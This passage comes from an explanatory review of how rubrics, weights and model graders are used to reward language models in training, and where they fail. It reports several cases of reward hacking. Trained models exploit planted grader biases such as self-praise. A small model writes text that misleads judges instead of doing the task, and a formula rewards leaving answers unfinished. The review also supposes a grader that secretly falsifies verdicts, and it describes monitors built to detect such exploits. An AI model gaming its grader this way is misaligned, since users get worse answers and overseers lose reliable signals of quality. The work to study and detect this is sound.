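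The damage was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. A stronger grader also reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall score fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. The paper's evidence that missing penalties cause the problem is correlational, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered part of a similar loss by changing only the aggregation. No physician compared the two models' answers, so the evidence for the reversal comes only from model judges.

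### Planting a known bias

Outside the laboratory, a grader has many biases at once and nobody knows when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they plant the bias themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores a response against the rubric, and another checks for a single irrelevant feature, such as a favoured word. The reward is

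$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so this is a generous bonus. It imitates a grader that gives credit for something the rubric never asked for.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with four planted biases each, and the model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had visibly separated the two scores and the feature was common among top-scoring responses. The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and bad responses contained the feature in the first 60 steps, with 1 meaning no association. The last column gives the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others. Without a planted bias, the trained model scored 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4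 on HealthBench.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

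Features that often accompanied good answers became common early in training, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise took longest to appear and hurt performance most on both benchmarks, so a short trial run could easily have missed it. Six runs are a small sample for a general rule about timing.

Wang and colleagues knew roughly when each exploit began, so they could test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from a training log, with no access to the separate bonus, and compares early responses with late ones. It found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps, at a cost of about five cents a run. A simpler monitor, which judged the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps without comparing one step with another, missed the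 exploit in three of the six runs. Every log contained an exploit, so the test could not measure false alarms.

As a partial check, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the unbiased rubric score by 0.095 on average.

### Graders that reason before they score

A grader that writes out its reasoning is usually more accurate, which might make it harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with overall scores from 0 to 9. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, and used those judges to train other models.

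Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up with near-perfect scores from that judge while its scores from the gold standard fell. Using a larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it.

Models trained with reasoning judges also scored highly with the gold-standard judge. Reading the outputs showed that one of them, a small Llama model, had earned its scores by writing text that misled judges instead of doing the task. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred the model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Warning the gold-standard judge about the pattern didn't help.

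A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicted whether models would exploit it. A 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard slightly better than a 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), yet only training with the 14B judge produced models that scored poorly against the gold standard. Giving the 14B judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold standard, raised its agreement to 89.7, but models still exploited it. The judge aggregated the rubric items implicitly, so the experiment doesn't test item-by-item grading.

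Given this result, a high score from an independent model judge is weak evidence that training has improved a model. A falling score, like the panel's in medicine, is harder to explain as a trick the model has learned.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the grader alone and make its mistakes harder to learn. At each training step, the software picks a random subset of the prompt's items and calculates the reward from those:

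$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if item $k$ stays and 0 if it drops out. All 16 responses in a GRPO group face the same subset, since otherwise a response could win by drawing easier items. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method costs nothing extra.

Many rubrics contain generic items such as "well organised", which a model can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. A fixed rubric rewards that template at every training step. With item dropout, the template earns this reward only at steps where those items are kept.

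On average, though, dropout shrinks every item's contribution by the same proportion, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that out. Any benefit must come from the added noise. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single item with a weight of 4 and the other through four items with a weight of 1 each. If each item has a 50% chance of being kept, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the single-item lead and 1 for the broad one. The noisier signal should slow the learning of tricks that exploit one item. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and it applies less well to a template that satisfies several generic items at once, because its lead is also spread across items.

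Block dropout, a refinement of item dropout, removes similarly worded items together. If two near-duplicate items each have a 50% chance of dropping out independently, both disappear only 25% of the time, compared with 50% when they drop out as a block.

The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers independently. The questions came from HealthBench's hard subset for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, with about half the items dropped at random.

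| Model and subject | Independent score: full rubric | With dropout | Gap to training grader: full rubric | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 43.9 |

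At best, dropout closed about a fifth of the gap between the two graders. In medicine, it closed about a twentieth for the 8B model, and the gap widened for the smallest model. Block dropout added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the independent score in all six settings. Dropping 60% of the items in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none.

Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. In science, the 8B model trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5 near step 200, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout barely changed the peak and mainly slowed the decline after it, so it is most useful when a developer can't tell that the peak has passed. The self-internalisation gap is meant to show when it has, but nobody has reported combining it with dropout.

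Nearly every setting was trained only once, and no person checked Claude's verdicts. Both graders also used the same items, and dropping items can't add a missing one, so the experiment measures only protection against grader mistakes.

### Looking for gaps before training

To fill gaps in a rubric, some methods regenerate items during training. Fan and Yoon add a general check that cuts the reward by up to half for answers that are irrelevant, incoherent or padded. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for gaps before training starts. A language model writes a response meant to meet every item while still containing a serious fault. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, the model revises the rubric until the response loses credit. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

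In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the revised one also checks the continent. The same procedure tightens loosely worded items, which can also prevent some grader mistakes.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the repaired rubrics picked the better response in 77.1% of benchmark pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the model wrote ordinary responses instead of deliberately faulty ones meant to fool the rubric. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. The search can only repair faults that the attacking model exploits and the judge detects, and a model in training produces far more responses than seven rounds of search can cover.

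## What the separation gives human overseers

When a model trained on a rubric starts giving bloated or misleading answers, how easily someone can find and correct the cause depends on which decisions people made and which they left to a language model.

### Who decides what

The last column of the table shows whether a person can read the weights and change them without retraining the model that produces the scores.

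| Design | Who writes the items | Who gives verdicts | Who sets the weights | Readable and changeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | People, from a written policy | Language model | Software fits them to rankings that follow from the policy | Yes; refitting takes minutes |
| Vanguard's search rubric | People, from experts' comments | Language model | Experts | Yes |
| Gunjal and colleagues, explicit | Language model | Language model | A model picks one of four labels; people set the number for each label | Yes |
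| Gunjal and colleagues, implicit | Language model | No separate verdicts, only an overall rating | The grader | No |
| Checklist feedback | Language model, plus one item that people added to every list | Language model and programs | Language model, except for the added item | Yes |
| ProRubric | Language model, which merges existing items into groups | Language model | Each group gets the sum of its items' weights | Yes |
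| RUBAS, fixed weights | GPT-5.1, from templates | Programs, plus a model that recognises refusals | People, for each of four dimensions | Yes |
| ArmoRM | People, who chose the rated attributes | Model trained on ratings | Network fitted to past preferences | Readable for each prompt; a general change means retraining the network |
| SteerLM | People, who chose the rated attributes | Model trained on ratings | No weights; users request target scores | Users can change the targets in every request |

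Models or programs do the grading in every row, so the designs differ mainly in who chooses the items and weights. People may be able to read the weights without having chosen them. For example, anyone can open the 130,000 checklists and edit a weight, but a language model wrote almost all of the weights.

In ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges rubric items into groups and proposes a weight for each group. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the software keeps these proposals only as notes and trains on the sums of the original weights, so the model can decide which items belong together but can't increase their total weight.

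RUBAS leaves even less to a language model. Loye and colleagues use templates such as "must call tool *t*", and GPT-5.1 chooses the templates that suit a task and fills in the tool. Ordinary programs then check every item except whether the model refused. This works because tool calls leave an exact record, so it wouldn't work for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a letter of condolence is kind.

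### What people can measure, change and limit

If the same items apply to many responses, people can measure the grader's error rate on each item, as OpenAI did with 518 hand-labelled responses. If they label 100 responses for an item and the grader gets 10 wrong, its estimated error rate is 10%. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4% and 16%.

Measuring how often the grader misjudges a particular item is harder when every prompt has its own items, because no single item comes up often enough. People can still check a random sample of verdicts, but that gives only an average error rate, which could hide a kind of item that the grader nearly always gets wrong. Templates like those in RUBAS help because people can measure the error rate for each template.

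People can also change priorities without collecting new labels. The two developers who disagreed about advice on burns used the same verdicts and got opposite rankings by changing three weights. With stored verdicts, rescoring old responses takes only arithmetic, whereas a reward model fitted to comparisons would need new comparisons reflecting the new priorities. In both cases, the trained model needs more training before its behaviour changes. Adding a new item also requires new verdicts.

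The third gain is a limit on how much damage one mistake can do. If verdicts run from 0 to 1 and all weights are positive, a wrong verdict on item $i$ changes a weighted average by at most

$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With ten equally weighted items and a score from 0 to 1, one error moves the score by at most 0.1, and three errors in the same direction by at most 0.3. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the grader is wrong about each item 10% of the time and its errors are independent, it makes three or more errors on only 7% of responses. A grader that gives one overall rating has no such limit and can lower a response's rating from 9 to 2 because of its tone.

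A single wrong judgment can move the score more when the weights are uneven. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, an error on the first item moves the score by 60% of the maximum. Penalties can increase the effect further. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts give each item a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding 0. Suppose such a rubric has 30 positive points and one penalty of 10. Scores are usually divided by the positive points only, so wrongly applying the penalty can lower a response's score by a third of the maximum.

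### When the limit gives little comfort

Errors often share a cause. A grader that mistakes length for thoroughness may wrongly credit half the items in a rubric. Grading the whole list in one call, as ProRubric's training grader does, may make such shared errors more likely. Using the same model as writer and grader may also do so, as in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, which trained Qwen3-30B with a frozen copy of that model as the grader.

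Gates and groups, such as the essential items of Yu and colleagues, loosen the limit on how much one verdict can change the score. In ProRubric's rubric for the car accident, one wrong verdict on the group about possible causes moves the score by 118/233, or 0.51. In RUBAS, breaking one strict rule gives an entire dimension a penalty score. These rules are meant to stop a response from making up for a serious failure with easy points, but they also stop correct verdicts on other items from making up for a grader's mistake. A developer therefore has to choose between limiting how far easy points can offset a failure and limiting the effect of grading errors.

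GRPO can also undo the limit after the score has been calculated. Suppose eight responses deserve the same score, but the grader wrongly credits one of them with an extra item. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that response an advantage of about 2.65 and the others −0.38. These values are the same whether the item carries 1% or 50% of the weight. A low-weight item matters much less when the responses' scores already differ for other reasons, so the limit is least useful when the rubric no longer distinguishes between the responses.

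### Value choices that return to the model

Leaving an item out of a rubric has the same effect as giving it a weight of 0, but the omission doesn't show in the list of weights. Choosing the items is therefore a larger decision than adjusting their weights. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues had people choose the items and limited each rubric to between two and ten, which forced them to decide what was essential. In most of the training schemes in the table, a language model chooses the items for each prompt.

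The grader also helps decide how much an answer must include to earn credit for an item. "Explains the risks" could require one sentence or a full discussion, and the weight doesn't settle which. Yu and colleagues trained their grader to reproduce the verdicts of several stronger models, using the median when those models disagreed. If one model gave no credit and two gave half credit, the target was half credit. The median protects against a single outlier, but if most of the models give too much credit for partial answers, the grader learns to do the same. People could correct this by labelling borderline examples themselves.

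Leniency can also be a practical problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports that models small enough to run locally were often too lenient when they graded rubrics directly. If a grader always marks an item as met, the weight someone gave that item no longer affects how outputs rank.

A model controls the weights more openly when it writes the items and also sets how much each one counts, or picks the labels that determine this, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Fitting the weights to data shifts the choice to whoever supplied the data. The annotators whose data trained ArmoRM's gate, for example, were not asked how much safety should count in a mathematics lesson.

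In *PRBench*, experts write both the items and their weights, and a separate expert then marks each item as valid or not. The experts agreed on 93.9% of items. That is reassuring about the items, but accepting a finished item is easier than writing the same one independently, and the figure doesn't measure whether two experts would choose the same weights.

### What model developers disclose

Developers of large models have confirmed that they train with rubrics but disclose much less about how they balance the items. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gives one of the fuller accounts in *Kimi K2* (2025). For tasks without checkable answers, its model K2 compares its own responses in pairs using three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the company's basic values for the assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write the third set for particular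 kinds of instruction.

People therefore help write the standards, but K2 decides how to weigh them. Even when Moonshot marks a rubric as mandatory, K2 may still weigh it against what the report calls its "internal priors", so failing that rubric doesn't automatically rule out a response. Throughout training, Moonshot updates K2's judging ability using tasks with checkable answers. This should make K2 better at recognising correct work, but a mathematics problem doesn't test whether K2 gives the right weight to tact when an honest answer would hurt.

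DeepSeek went further and replaced conventional reward models with rubrics and a grader that writes out its judgments (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The model being trained is also the grader, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs little human annotation. Its description of the method doesn't cover who writes the rubrics, who weights the items, or how often the grader gets an item wrong.

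Human checks of a grader also go out of date when the grader changes during training. An error rate measured at step 100 may not hold at step 500, and people have to label new responses to find out. Self-preference is another concern because the grader is always judging its own answers.

DeepSeek also sets weights outside the rubrics. It trains separate specialist models, then trains one final model to match them all, giving each specialist a weight typically based on its relative importance. Someone with every rubric and item weight would still need these specialist weights to know how strongly each specialist influenced the final model.

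OpenAI published its items and fitting code in 2024. For GPT-5, it used the newer safe-completion training, according to the model's system card (OpenAI's safety report). The reward in that training has no item weights for outsiders to question.

### Formulas that customers write

Training platforms have given some customers more direct control. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, describes a "multigrader", which combines several graders using a formula the customer writes. The graders can be programs, measures of text similarity or language models. The formula can use arithmetic and functions such as minimum, maximum and logarithm.

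In the guide's example, a model has to extract a person's name and email address. The name earns partial credit for being close, the email earns 1 only if it is exactly right, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{name} + \text{email}}{2}$$

If the two scores are averaged, a response with a name score of 0.9 and the wrong email gets 0.45. If the customer decides that a wrong email makes the whole result useless, they can multiply the scores instead, which gives the response 0, without relabeling anything or retraining a grader. But if the grader mistakenly marks a correct email wrong, the response now loses its entire score.

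The customer controls the formula, but a model grader can still have a lot of discretion. In one sample prompt from the guide, a grader gives 1 for an exact match and 0.5 if the answer is "somewhat similar in meaning", so the grader decides which answers are similar enough to earn the 0.5 the customer has set. OpenAI advises customers to check that the grader ranks answers as their experts do, and to compare its scores with expert evaluations when looking for reward hacking.

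OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) lost access on 7 May 2026. Remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes the same kind of formula on its own platform. In mid-2026 the platform supported training for o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. The only language models it offered as graders were GPT-4o and o3-mini, both much older than the best graders then available. Microsoft suggests that a large gap between rewards on training and validation prompts may be a sign of reward hacking. That check would miss a trick that works on all prompts, because the same grader scores both sets. Expert evaluations, which OpenAI recommends, could catch it.

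### Control over values, or only a view of them

Supporters of the separation argue that it leaves value choices to people. Mu and colleagues wrote detailed rules because general principles had left the AI to decide what was harmful. Chen and colleagues expect rubrics to become the lasting means of getting machines to do what people intend.

The case for separation is stronger if the grader might have preferences of its own. A grader that gives overall ratings could favour certain answers by weighing their qualities differently, without stating anything false. If it judges only individual items and a formula weighs them, it has to give wrong verdicts to change the result, and each verdict stays on record for people to check.

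Finding those verdicts may still be difficult. Suppose ordinary mistakes affect 5% of verdicts and a biased grader falsifies another 1%. In a random sample of 300, the expected number of errors rises from 15 to 18, which is within the chance variation of about 4 either way. People would be more likely to notice the bias if they looked at which responses the errors helped, since honest mistakes are less likely to keep favouring the same kind of answer.

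A grader can also exploit borderline items without giving a clearly wrong verdict. Experts grading financial reports disagreed on about a fifth of the items. If two of ten equally weighted items are borderline, the grader can move a response's score by 0.2. By being generous to one response and strict with another, it can change the gap between them by 0.4, enough to decide many comparisons.

Critics can therefore reply that the separation mostly makes value choices visible, while much of the discretion stays with the models that write and grade the items. Chen and colleagues' definition of a rubric supports this reply. It requires criteria to be explicit, structured, separable and verifiable, but criteria can have all these properties without a human author. Chen and colleagues also describe agents that write and revise their own rubrics as they learn, so people could read such a rubric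 without having chosen anything in it.

The critics are more accurate about most training rubrics, because few people will read 20,000 machine-written lists. The supporters' case is stronger for a short list of recurring items that people write, illustrate with borderline examples and test against their own labels.

A visible formula is still useful because outsiders can find flaws in it that they couldn't find in a reward model's parameters. In RUBAS, an attempt that runs out of space before finishing gets a fixed reward of −0.5. A finished attempt gets a score from −1 to 1, and the score falls below −0.5 if the attempt meets less than a quarter of its items by weight. A model that would score this low can therefore get a higher reward by not finishing, and anyone who reads the formula can see this before training starts.
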